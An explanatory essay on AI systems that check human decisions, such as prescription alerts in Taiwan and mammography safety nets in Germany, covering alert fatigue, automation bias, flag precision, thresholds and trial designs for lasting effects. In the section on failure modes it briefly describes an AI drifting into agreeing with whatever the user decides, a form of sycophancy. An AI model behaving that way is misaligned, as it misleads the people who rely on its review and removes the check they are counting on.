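# AI as a continuous check on human decisions: whether it stays effective or erodes

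## What an AI check on human decisions is, and what it means for it to last

In an AI check on human decisions, a person makes the decisions and an AI system reviews each one, objecting when its own assessment differs. The person keeps the final say. Hospitals already run such checks on prescriptions, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) examines one that clinics in Nairobi tried on the work of primary-care clinicians. A check that catches errors when it is new may not still catch them after a year of daily use, and finding out whether it does is difficult.

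One well-documented AI check is MedGuard, a machine-learning system that outpatient doctors at a hospital in Taichung, Taiwan, began using in 2023. It compares each prescription, as the doctor issues it, with the diagnoses on the same sheet, using a table of drug and diagnosis pairs that the developers drew from 1.3 billion prescriptions in Taiwan's national insurance records. For example, if a doctor prescribes azathioprine, which suppresses the immune system, and the sheet lists only diabetes, a severe soft-tissue infection and insomnia, MedGuard shows an alert because none of those diagnoses accounts for the drug. It also suggests diagnoses that would. The doctor can accept one of them, enter another, change the prescription or dismiss the alert.

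Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, followed 44 doctors and 438,558 prescriptions over that year. MedGuard raised an alert on 2.28% of the prescriptions. The doctors acted on 56.55% of those alerts overall, but the monthly share fell from 72% to 51% and then levelled off.

Acceptance could have fallen because doctors were tiring of the alerts or because they were learning from them. Liu and colleagues favour the second explanation. They suggest that once doctors stopped making obvious slips, the remaining alerts concerned borderline cases, which doctors had better reason to refuse. The average could also have fallen without any doctors changing their habits, because departments joined throughout the year and their acceptance rates ranged from 96.59% in ophthalmology to zero in surgery, which joined only in March. The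 study had no comparison group, and some of its authors work for the company that makes MedGuard. Acting on an alert often meant adding a missing diagnosis to the record, and the study didn't measure whether patients did better. Even with a year of data on nearly half a million decisions, we can't tell whether the check was becoming less effective.

### The loop

In every version of this arrangement, a person makes a decision and the AI compares it with something. Older hospital software uses a set of fixed rules for the comparison, and MedGuard uses a table of statistical associations. Researchers are now trying language models in this role. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes a crossover study by Ong and colleagues in which a model and a physician together detected more medication errors than either did alone.

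The AI then either raises a flag, meaning an objection to that particular decision, or stays silent. It stays silent on most decisions, including almost 98% of prescriptions in Taichung. Some of those decisions are wrong, and these are misses. In earlier tests in five Taiwanese hospitals, MedGuard's sensitivity, the share of inappropriate prescriptions it detects, was 80% to 96%, so it would miss between 4 and 20 of every 100 inappropriate prescriptions. The opposite error is a false alarm, a flag against a correct decision. How often flags are right depends heavily on how rare errors are, and systems differ enormously in how many flags they raise. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware, a machine-learning check at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, generated close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's rule-based system.

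After the AI flags a decision, the person either changes it or overrides the flag by keeping it. Research on alarms has separate terms for how people respond to flags and to silence. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) defines compliance as acting when the alarm sounds and reliance as refraining from action when it does not. The study measures both by how much evidence a person wants before acting, compared with the same person working alone. Compliance is how far that threshold drops after an alarm, and reliance is how far it rises after an all-clear. The all-clear in the study was a green bar with the word "Pass", but most AI checks show nothing when they find no problem. Reliance then means accepting the lack of an alarm as a true picture of the world, which is how *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*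 defines it.

A later outcome may show whether the person or the AI was right, but often there is no such outcome, or it comes too late for anyone to connect it with the flag. The person and the AI both adjust whether or not they get this feedback.

People change their decisions just because a machine might correct them. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) reports that after tennis introduced Hawk-Eye, the camera system that reviews line calls, umpires became more likely to call close balls in, with the adjusted rate of "in" calls rising from 42.8% to 49.0%. They made fewer mistakes on balls that had landed in and more on balls that had landed out. However, Hawk-Eye's ruling is binding. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026), on baseball umpires, distinguishes reviews that can overturn a human decision from reviews that only inform it. An AI check, as defined here,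 only informs the decision, so its effect depends on the person's willingness to reconsider.

The AI can change too. MedGuard lets a doctor who dislikes the suggested diagnoses type in another, which can then affect later recommendations. This is sensible when the doctor is right, but if the doctor is wrong, the AI can end up repeating the mistake it was meant to catch.

Under an AI check, a person works through the case before seeing the AI's view, so they have their own answer to compare with any flag it raises. Much of the debate about people and AI concerns the reverse arrangement, in which the machine decides and a person approves. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted by Simon Willison (2023), expects the approver's job to shrink to "just press the green button". Findings about approvers are relevant to how attention fades when a machine is nearly always right, but they are a poor guide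 to how someone weighs an objection to a decision they have already made.

### Four ways of failing

People may stop heeding flags, including correct ones, usually after many false or repeated ones. Clinicians call this alert fatigue. People may also abandon good decisions because the AI flagged them. This is automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence for it deserves. A subtler failure is complacency, where people check their own work less because they think a machine is checking it, so more errors reach the AI and nobody catches the ones it misses. The AI may also come to agree with whatever the person decides. In language models this is one form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

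People often use two looser terms when discussing such checks. "Rubber-stamping" fits an AI that agrees with everything, because it is no longer reviewing the decisions. When a person checks an AI's decisions instead, the term applies to the person. "Misplaced trust" covers both automation bias, which is too much trust in the AI's flags, and complacency, which is too much trust in the absence of flags. Neither term fits alert fatigue, where people trust the check too little.

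The distinction matters in practice because a single dashboard figure can hide it. A falling override rate may mean that the flags have improved, that users have become more deferential, or that the AI now objects only when it predicts users will agree. A hospital that reduces alert fatigue by cutting the number of flags also lengthens the periods without flags, when users can become complacent.

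### Four quantities that define a lasting effect

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, frame the question so that a trial can answer it. They ask how good the outcome of a person's decision on a given date would be, on average, under different histories of contact with the AI. Four histories matter. The figures beside them are invented and show the number of right decisions per 100 one year after the check begins.

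| Name | Check before this date? | Check now? | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | No | 90 |
| New | No | Yes | 94 |
| Practised | Yes, on every decision | Yes | 88 |
| Removed | Yes, on every decision | No | 85 |

Each of the four effects is a subtraction between two rows:

- The global effect is practised minus never: what the organisation gains by having the check everywhere, all the time. Here it is −2.
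- The immediate effect is new minus never: what the check does for someone meeting it for the first time. Here it is +4.
- The habituation effect is practised minus new: what long use has added or taken away. Here it is −6.
- The skilling effect is removed minus never: how practised users do without the check, compared with people who never had it. Here it is −5.

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the "new" row cancels:

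(practised − never) = (new − never) + (practised − new), or −2 = 4 − 6.

On the first day nobody has a history with the check, so the habituation effect is zero and the global effect equals the immediate one. Suppose that is also +4. A hospital that tested the check in its opening week would find four more right decisions in every hundred, and would keep it. A year later, the hospital makes two fewer right decisions in every hundred than if it had never installed the check. Anyone watching the flags would still see them helping, because switching the check off would lower practised users from 88 right decisions per hundred to 85.

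A check is lastingly effective when its global effect stays above zero after long use. The signs of the immediate and habituation effects help people decide what to do. When the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, people need time to get used to the tool, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before anyone uses it on actual cases. Anyone who judged such a tool by a short trial would reject it. When the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect is negative, as in the table, growing over-reliance and growing neglect can produce the same numbers, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing users to find out which is happening.

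These definitions assume that the AI stays fixed throughout the trial. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that language models break this assumption because they can change their output as they build up context about a user. The subtractions could still be done for an AI that adapts, but the habituation effect would no longer separate changes in the person from changes in the AI.

Which of the four numbers matters most depends on what the check is for. People concerned with AI's longer future want checks against rare and very large mistakes. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2025), published by Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that good AI assistants could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people make sense of fast-moving situations. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes "guardian angels" that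 watch a person's mail and documents and whose response to a likely regret ranges from nothing, to a faint visual cue, to an explicit warning. It says they would need to be highly reliable before users tolerated them. Such a check may run for years before the decision that justifies it, so its immediate effect is nearly irrelevant. The global effect on a very practised user matters more, as does the skilling effect if the system is down that day.

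### Why ordinary trials miss the change

A common way to test a decision aid is to show or hide the AI's output at random for each patient. This design is inexpensive and sound for many purposes. Its weakness here is that the same person handles cases with and without the AI's output, and carries habits from one kind to the other.

Suppose that, in the invented hospital, using the check on half of cases for a year does half the damage of using it on all of them. Decisions with the check would then stand at 91 per 100, midway between new and practised, and decisions without it at 87.5, midway between never and removed. The trial would measure a benefit of 3.5, although the true global effect is −2. The unassisted cases were supposed to show how doctors decide on their own, but these doctors have spent the year using the check on their other cases.

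Wang and Baiocchi work out the size of the error in three deliberately simple models. In their model of alert fatigue, each wrong recommendation makes the person less likely to follow later ones. The case-by-case trial overstates the benefit because its subjects see only some of the wrong recommendations they would see if the AI assisted with every case. Over a long trial, the overstatement for a better-than-chance AI is largest when the AI is right 75% of the time. An AI that is nearly always right causes little fatigue, and people lose little by ignoring one that is barely better than chance. With half the cases assisted and the strongest fatigue in their simulations, their formula gives an error of 1.25 percentage points. That error is modest, but the models assume that using the AI doesn't change how well people perform without it, and in the invented hospital the decline in unaided performance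 accounts for a good part of the gap.

In their model of growing automation bias, by contrast, the trial understates the benefit of an AI that beats chance. This is because the model assumes that whether a person agrees with the AI has nothing to do with whether the AI is right. Such a person can never be more accurate than the AI, so deferring more is always an improvement. Real experts often know things the AI does not, so for them growing deference can do harm. In the third model, people gradually learn when to follow the AI and when not to, and the trial also understates the benefit.

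Assigning each person either always or never to have the check gives the global effect without this bias, but it cannot separate the immediate effect from habituation. To separate them, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", in which some people always have the check, some never do, some receive it at staggered dates, and some lose it at staggered dates. At any date after the first, the trial covers all four rows of the table. Taichung's departments also joined at staggered dates, and could have supplied half of such a design if the hospital had randomized the order.

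The drawback of the double wedge is that it needs many decision-makers. In the simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case switching only with more than roughly 175 decision-makers when past exposure mattered a great deal, and more than roughly 3,678 when it mattered little. The median trial in the literature has 89.

That median comes from their review of randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, in papers from January 2023 to June 2026. An AI research tool searched for and screened the papers, and Wang corrected its data by hand. All 274 trials exposed somebody to the algorithm more than once, but only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lasted after the assistance stopped. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written case descriptions. The median participant made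 28 decisions. The average doctor in the Taichung study issued about 10,000 prescriptions in the year and would have expected less than one flag in 28 of them.

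## How often a flag is right, and what false alarms cost

Suppose a doctor writes 10,000 prescriptions in a year, about as many as the average doctor in the Taichung study, and gets 2% of them wrong. An AI checks every prescription and flags 90% of the wrong ones (its sensitivity) and 10% of the right ones (its false-alarm rate). The figures are invented, though the sensitivity is within the range that MedGuard reached in its early tests.

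Of the doctor's 10,000 prescriptions, 200 contain errors, and the AI flags 180 of them. It also raises false alarms on 980 of the 9,800 correct prescriptions. The AI therefore judges 90% of prescriptions correctly, but only 180 of its 1,160 flags are right, a precision of about 16%.

This is an application of Bayes' rule. If e is the person's error rate, s the AI's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, then

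precision = e × s / (e × s + (1 − e) × f).

The table gives the result for three cases, per 10,000 decisions.

| Person's error rate | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

The false-alarm rate matters so much because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. Cutting it from 10% to 1% quadruples precision, while raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would only lift it from 16% to 17%.

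The last row has the same AI as the first but a doctor who makes fewer errors. A check that teaches its users well therefore makes its own flags less precise. The real drop could be slightly larger, because people probably learn first to avoid the errors the AI points out. If the AI would have caught all 100 of the errors the doctor stopped making, 80 true flags would remain and the precision would be 7.5%. This supports, but doesn't prove, Liu and colleagues' view that doctors accepted fewer of MedGuard's alerts because they were learning from them.

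A flag with a precision of 16% is still informative. A prescription has a 2% chance of being wrong before the AI reviews it. That chance rises to 16% if the AI flags it and falls to about 0.2% if it doesn't, because only 20 of the 8,840 unflagged prescriptions are wrong. Whether a 16% chance of error justifies interrupting someone depends on how harmful the error would be and how disruptive the interruption is.

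### Choosing the threshold

Signal detection theory, the standard account of how people and machines pick out rare events from noisy evidence, explains why developers can't simply reduce false alarms without letting more errors through. An AI check typically gives each decision a score for how suspicious it looks. Wrong decisions tend to score higher than right ones, but the two groups overlap, since an unusual prescription can be correct and a mistaken one can look ordinary. The developers choose a threshold, and the AI flags every decision that scores above it. Lowering the threshold increases both the errors caught and the false alarms, and raising it reduces both.

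The usual measure of how well the scores separate the two groups is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For 90% and 10% the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, which gives a d′ of 2.56. Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged. If the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, the invented AI could work at any of these settings when the doctor errs in 2% of decisions:

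| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | True flags | False alarms | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 180 | 980 | 20 | 16% |
| 5% | 82% | 164 | 490 | 36 | 25% |
| 1% | 59% | 119 | 98 | 81 | 55% |

With this AI, a false-alarm rate of 1% means four times as many misses. Achieving the 90% sensitivity and 1% false alarms in the earlier table requires a better AI, with a d′ of about 3.6. Swets, Dawes and Monahan's *Better Decisions through Science* distinguishes making a diagnosis more accurate from making it more useful at a given level of accuracy by ensuring that the true cases it finds don't come with an unreasonable number of false alarms.

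The best setting depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Flagging a decision is worthwhile when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the benefit of correcting it, exceeds the chance that it is right, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a disease that should be treated whenever a patient's risk is 5% or more. This threshold implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, because the odds at 5% are 1 to 19. At that ratio, each true flag in the table earns one point and each false alarm loses a nineteenth of a point. The three settings then score 128, 138 and 114, so the middle one is best.

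A threshold stops being the best one if the doctor improves. If the doctor's error rate falls to 1%, a given score is weaker evidence of a mistake, and the best threshold has a false-alarm rate of about 2.7% and a sensitivity of about 74%. A threshold that suited the users when the check was new can therefore be too low a year later, even if the software hasn't changed. The cases can change as well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 screening sites in Britain's National Health Service, the data differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed resetting.

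### Alarms for rare events

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) showed analytically in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even if a collision-warning system has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, most of its alarms can still be false, because drivers are so rarely about to crash. Better sensors help, but practical limits keep detection from being perfect. Parasuraman and his colleagues therefore argued that designers should consider precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as well as the usual two rates.

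When danger is rare, even an accurate alarm can be wrong almost every time it sounds. Suppose that one moment in 100,000 is dangerous, and that an alarm detects 99.9% of dangerous moments and sounds in 0.1% of safe ones. About 1% of its alarms would be right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000, as low as the rate of danger. Forethought is interested in checks against rare, catastrophic decisions, which face the same problem. Preventing a catastrophe may justify many false alarms, but someone has to examine each of them.

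Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on how people use automation and found that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect a system. These alarms often occur because the system's designers ignored how rare the condition was when they balanced false alarms against misses. Wickens and Colcombe write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that designers tend to set a low threshold for alarms because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. They cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, which found that a person and an alarm together may do better than the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

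However, Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments favoured a low threshold. Student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while an imperfect alert helped them watch for conflicts with other aircraft. In 80 encounters, the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms with the neutral threshold, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms with the lower one. The pilots did better at both judging conflicts and tracking with the lower threshold. But more than half of the encounters were real conflicts, so even at that threshold 42 of 58 alerts (72%) were right. The experiments are good evidence that people can tolerate some extra false alarms when errors are common, but they provide little evidence about a check on a doctor who is right 98% of the time.

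Designers can also reduce false alarms by having the system warn about a more common event. *False Alarms and Human-Machine Warning Systems* suggests predicting possible traffic conflicts, which are more common than collisions. Some of those warnings will seem unnecessary to the driver, but Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish them from random alarms that the driver can't interpret, and found that only the random alarms lowered trust. MedGuard similarly flags drugs that no listed diagnosis explains, which are probably much more common than prescriptions that would injure someone, though its developers may not have chosen this to reduce false alarms. The drawback is that a correct flag is often less useful, since it may only lead the doctor to complete the record.

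### When a check does net harm

The scoring used above to choose a threshold treats every flag as if someone acted on it. Under an AI check the person can override a flag, so the value of the check also depends on which flags people accept. For each decision,

net value = (e × s × a × B) − ((1 − e) × f × b × H) − ((e × s + (1 − e) × f) × c).

The new letters are:

- a, the share of true flags that the person accepts
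- b, the share of false alarms that the person accepts
- B, the benefit of correcting an error
- H, the harm of reversing a right decision
- c, the cost of the time that each flag takes.

The first term counts the errors the check corrects, and the second counts the right decisions it turns into errors. The third applies to every flag, whether or not the person accepts it. If people accepted every flag and flags took no time, the formula would reduce to the standard comparison of benefits and harms for a prediction model, which *Tailored Bayes* sets out.

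Suppose correcting an error earns one point and changing a right decision to a wrong one loses one point. Each flag takes a minute to check, and the hospital would spend 100 minutes of a doctor's time to prevent one error, so c is 0.01. The AI has its original sensitivity of 90% and false-alarm rate of 10%. The table shows results for four users, again per 10,000 decisions.

| User | Error rate | True flags accepted | False alarms accepted | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Cost of time | Net value |
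|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 2% | 80% | 8% | 144 | 78 | 12 | +54 |
| Deferential | 2% | 80% | 20% | 144 | 196 | 12 | −64 |
| Inattentive | 2% | 5% | 0% | 9 | 0 | 12 | −3 |
| Improved | 1% | 80% | 8% | 72 | 79 | 11 | −18 |

The check does harm even though the deferential user rejects four out of five false alarms. At a precision of 16%, there are 5.4 false alarms for every true flag, so the user must be at least 5.4 times as likely to accept a true flag as a false alarm for the check to break even, leaving time aside. At a precision of 8%, that ratio is 11. At 65%, even a user who accepted every flag would make fewer errors overall, because they would correct 180 errors and turn 98 right decisions into wrong ones.

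The only harm to the inattentive user is lost time. This user never changes a right decision to a wrong one, but spends 1,160 minutes a year dealing with flags to correct nine errors.

The improved user responds to flags exactly as the discerning one does, and is harmed by them only because fewer of the flags are right. If the check is what cut the doctor's error rate from 2% to 1%, the doctor now ends the year with about 107 wrong prescriptions, compared with 200 if the hospital had never installed it, so the check's overall effect is strongly positive. But the flags themselves have begun to do slight harm, so the hospital should raise the threshold. It could even switch the check off for a while, provided the doctor keeps the better habits.

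How often people accept flags can depend on how many of the flags are right. Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance*, put 40 drivers in a simulator that warned of several kinds of collision. When three-quarters of the warnings were true, the drivers correctly took no action on 98.3% of the false ones. When only a quarter were true, that figure fell to 60.7%. With the less precise system, drivers therefore got three times as many false alarms and reacted to a much larger share of them. They had only seconds to respond, and a doctor with time to look again might do better. But the result is a reason not to assume that people automatically become more sceptical as flags become less accurate.

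### A safety net in German breast screening

PRAIM, a German study, shows what a check with low precision can achieve in practice. In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they and a head radiologist hold a consensus conference to decide whether to recall her for more tests. The study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used software from the company Vara.

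That software has a feature Vara calls the safety net, which is an AI check in the sense used here. The radiologist first reads the scan without seeing whether the AI finds it highly suspicious. If the radiologist marks the scan as normal but the AI finds it highly suspicious, an alert outlines the suspicious region, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the suggestion. The developers tuned this feature to avoid false alarms and set its threshold so that about 1.5% of scans would exceed it.

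The AI's score exceeded the threshold for 3,959 women. The alert appeared for only 2,233 of them, fewer than one in a hundred of those screened, because it appears only after a normal reading. From there the numbers fell as follows:

| Stage | Number | Share of alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown after a normal reading | 2,233 | 100% |
| Alerts that radiologists accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Women recalled | 541 | 24% |
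| Cancers found | 204 | 9% |

Counting only confirmed cancers, the precision was about 9%, close to the invented check's precision with the improved doctor. The true figure could be higher, since some of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected may have been right. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow those women for two to three years to look for cancers.

For the 204 cancers found, 337 women came back for tests that found no cancer, or about 1.7 women per cancer. The benefits exceed the harm of these unnecessary recalls if finding a cancer early is worth more than 1.7 times the harm of one recall, and most people would value it far more than that. The extra reading time was also modest. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans on which the AI gave no opinion. With 11 alerts for each cancer, this adds roughly 13 minutes of reading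 per cancer found, and perhaps less, because the safety-net scans may have been harder to read anyway. The conferences took additional time.

Low precision was acceptable here mainly because a false alarm did little damage. Accepting an alert only sent the case to a conference, where other radiologists could stop it, and about half of the accepted alerts went no further. Even a recall led to more tests rather than straight to treatment. The same precision would be far more dangerous if accepting a flag meant immediately withdrawing a drug the patient needed.

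The count of 204 cancers may somewhat overstate the benefit of the flags. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but each woman had a second reader who might have caught some. Of the 204, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that in some women would never become dangerous, compared with 19% of all cancers in the study. For some of these women, a correct flag may have led to treatment they didn't need. An earlier study is more reassuring on this point. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) added an AI to the usual two human readers to pick out cases for further review. It also found additional cancers, most of them aggressive, according to Eisemann and colleagues.

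In PRAIM, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the group with AI support and 5.7 in the other group, with no rise in recalls. This main result is weaker evidence about the safety net than the counts above. The software also helped in a different way, by labelling more than half of all scans as normal before anyone read them, which may explain why recalls didn't rise. The radiologists also chose for each scan whether to use the software. Some used it for the scans labelled normal and switched to their old viewer for the rest, so the researchers had to correct for this statistically. The data come from the radiologists' first period with the system, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the results might change as radiologists get used to it.

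### Missed liver lesions

A more recent trial in China found similar benefits, but the consequences of its false alarms are unclear. *AI safety net catches missed liver tumors* (Yesil, 2026) describes the study, published in *Nature Medicine*. An AI system called LiON read the CT scans of 10,333 patients in routine care. Together, the AI and the radiologists found 51 liver lesions overlooked in the original reports, 15 of them malignant. Radiologists amended 37 reports, and 22 cases went to a team of specialists or led to a change in treatment.

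That is about 1.5 missed cancers per 1,000 patients, roughly twice the rate at which PRAIM's safety net found them, although people who have a detailed liver scan are much more likely to have cancer than women attending routine screening. Yesil doesn't report how many times the AI disagreed with the radiologists, so nobody can calculate its precision. About half of the disagreements revealed an overlooked lesion if there were 100 in total, but fewer than 3% did if there were 2,000. Yesil notes that a trial with no comparison group can't show how much strain false alarms would put on radiologists over time.

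According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah (2025), the AI processed each day's scans for review the next day, and a dedicated senior radiologist examined every disagreement between the AI and the original report. With this arrangement, one specialist handled the false alarms and most radiologists would hardly notice them. This makes the trial good evidence that the AI can find what radiologists overlook, but poor evidence about whether the original radiologists would have heeded it. The trial also took place at a single hospital and enrolled patients for only two months.

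A trial of 40,000 patients that began in August 2026 should provide more evidence on this. According to Tundra Space's *A Multicenter Randomized Controlled Trial of AI-Assisted Reading*, radiologists will save their own assessment of a scan before they see the AI's output, and can then revise their report. The trial compares days when a centre uses the AI with days when it doesn't, which should give a fair estimate of what the AI adds on a given day. But if the same radiologists work on both kinds of day, the comparison will have the same weakness as trials that switch the AI on and off between patients.

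## Why people stop heeding flags

A doctor may dismiss a correct flag because most earlier flags were wrong and this one looks wrong too. The doctor may have seen so many similar alerts that this one barely registers. Or the waiting room may be full, leaving no time to read it. All three causes count as alert fatigue and raise the override rate, but a better AI would affect each one differently.

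Reasoned discounting is a sensible response to a source that is often wrong. If the flags become more precise, people should start heeding them again once they notice the change. Loss of attention through repetition depends on how many flags people see and how alike they look, so it could persist even if every flag were right. Psychologists call this habituation. Wang and Baiocchi's term "habituation effect" is broader and covers every change that long use brings. Lack of time depends on workload, and a precise flag takes about as long to read as an imprecise one.

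Improving the AI is a poor way to find out which cause is at work, because a more precise AI usually raises fewer flags. For the doctor in the earlier example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% also cuts the number of flags from 1,160 a year to 278. The doctor then has more reason to trust each flag, sees fewer of them and has more time for each. Other comparisons separate the causes better:

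| Cause | More precise flags, same number | After a week away | In a busy hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned discounting | Heeding rises as people notice | No change | Little change |
| Loss of attention | Little change | Heeding partly recovers | Little change |
| Lack of time | Little change | No lasting change | Heeding falls |

### A simple model of discounting

Suppose that people judge the next flag by how the previous ones turned out. Let h be the chance that a person heeds the next flag. After each flag,

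new h = old h + k × (r − old h).

Here r is 1 if the flag seemed right and 0 if it seemed wrong. The number k, between 0 and 1, is how strongly a single flag changes the person's mind. If a share p of flags seems right, then after n flags the average value of h is

p + (1 − k)ⁿ × (starting h − p).

The chance of heeding a flag therefore moves towards p, and each flag closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap.

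Suppose a doctor starts out heeding 90% of flags, k is 0.05, and 16% of the AI's flags are right. If the doctor can always tell afterwards whether a flag was right, the share they heed falls to 60% after 10 flags, 22% after 50 and 16% after 100. At 1,160 flags a year, the doctor would get the first 50 in about two weeks.

Now suppose the developers install the better AI, whose flags are right 65% of the time. After 50 of its flags, the doctor heeds 61% of them. But this AI raises only 278 flags a year, so reaching 50 takes about nine weeks. The doctor regains trust far more slowly than they lost it because there are fewer flags to learn from.

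Recovery is slower still if people learn only from the flags they look into. A doctor who heeds 16% of flags and dismisses the rest unread would need roughly 120 flags, or five months, to reach the same point. If the doctor also assumes that every flag dismissed unread was a false alarm, h keeps falling towards zero unless every flag is right, and the doctor never discovers that the AI has improved.

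The model also predicts that if a check for a very rare mistake raises 99 false alarms in a row, the same doctor would heed the hundredth flag less than 1% of the time.

One weakness of the model is that it assumes first impressions fade. With k at 0.05, an early mistake has about 8% of its original influence after 50 more flags. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical in later decisions, so mistakes in the first week may matter more than the formula implies.

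### From crying wolf to probability matching

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how false alarms affect fear and protective behaviour. In some of the experiments, people went through three successive warnings over three minutes before a threatened electric shock, and could protect themselves at any point. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began, and Breznitz concluded that the timing of this decision might explain how fear and protective behaviour are related. If people decide that early, their memory of previous alarms probably influences them more than the later warnings do.

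Later experiments measured how closely people's responses follow an alarm's reliability. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% took an all-or-none approach. In Bliss's dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), which also tested 138 students, the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

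The updating model predicts that people will end up responding to alarms at the rate the alarms are true. This is rarely the best policy, whether the two kinds of error are equally bad or missing a true alarm is much worse. If 25% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time. If missing a true alarm is much worse than acting on a false one, it's better to respond to all of them.

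People can also appear to be matching on average when few of them are. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students did arithmetic while an alarm system monitored a simulated chemical plant's output. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were right, depending on the group, and students had no way to check them. The average response rate rose with precision, much as in Bliss's experiment. But of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some and three responded to nearly all.

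Manzey and colleagues then let a new group of 80 students check each alarm against reliable data, which took them away from the arithmetic for about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even students whose alarms were wrong 90% of the time checked most of them, and they made the right decision on 98% of alarms. In a third experiment, each check took about 14 seconds, and students still checked most alarms in every group except the one with the most precise alarms.

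In a fourth experiment, the students had to do another task at the same time. Those with the least precise alarms ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. The alarms were as precise as before, so low precision can't be the whole explanation. Low precision led students to ignore alarms when they couldn't check them or were too busy to.

When an AI checks a doctor's decisions, the doctor can usually look at the case again, which is closer to the second experiment than the first. This is encouraging for quiet clinics, but less so for crowded ones. However, the participants were paid students working in blocks of about 13 minutes, so the experiments can't show whether people would keep checking after six months of mostly false alarms.

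The ability to check flags also matters because two doctors who accept the same share of flags can get very different results. Suppose that 16% of flags are right and each doctor accepts about 16% of all flags. In the earlier example, a doctor who picks flags at random corrects 29 errors and spoils 157 right decisions. A doctor who accepts every correct flag and rejects every false alarm corrects 180 errors and spoils nothing. A hospital therefore can't tell from the overall acceptance rate how well its doctors distinguish correct flags from false alarms.

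### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Joachim Meyer, who introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance, reasoned that each should depend on a different kind of error. False alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make alarms less believable, while misses should reduce only reliance, because they make silence less believable.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Failures occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Dixon and colleagues told the students which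 kind of mistake to expect.

| Alarm | Average time to report a failure | Accuracy (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

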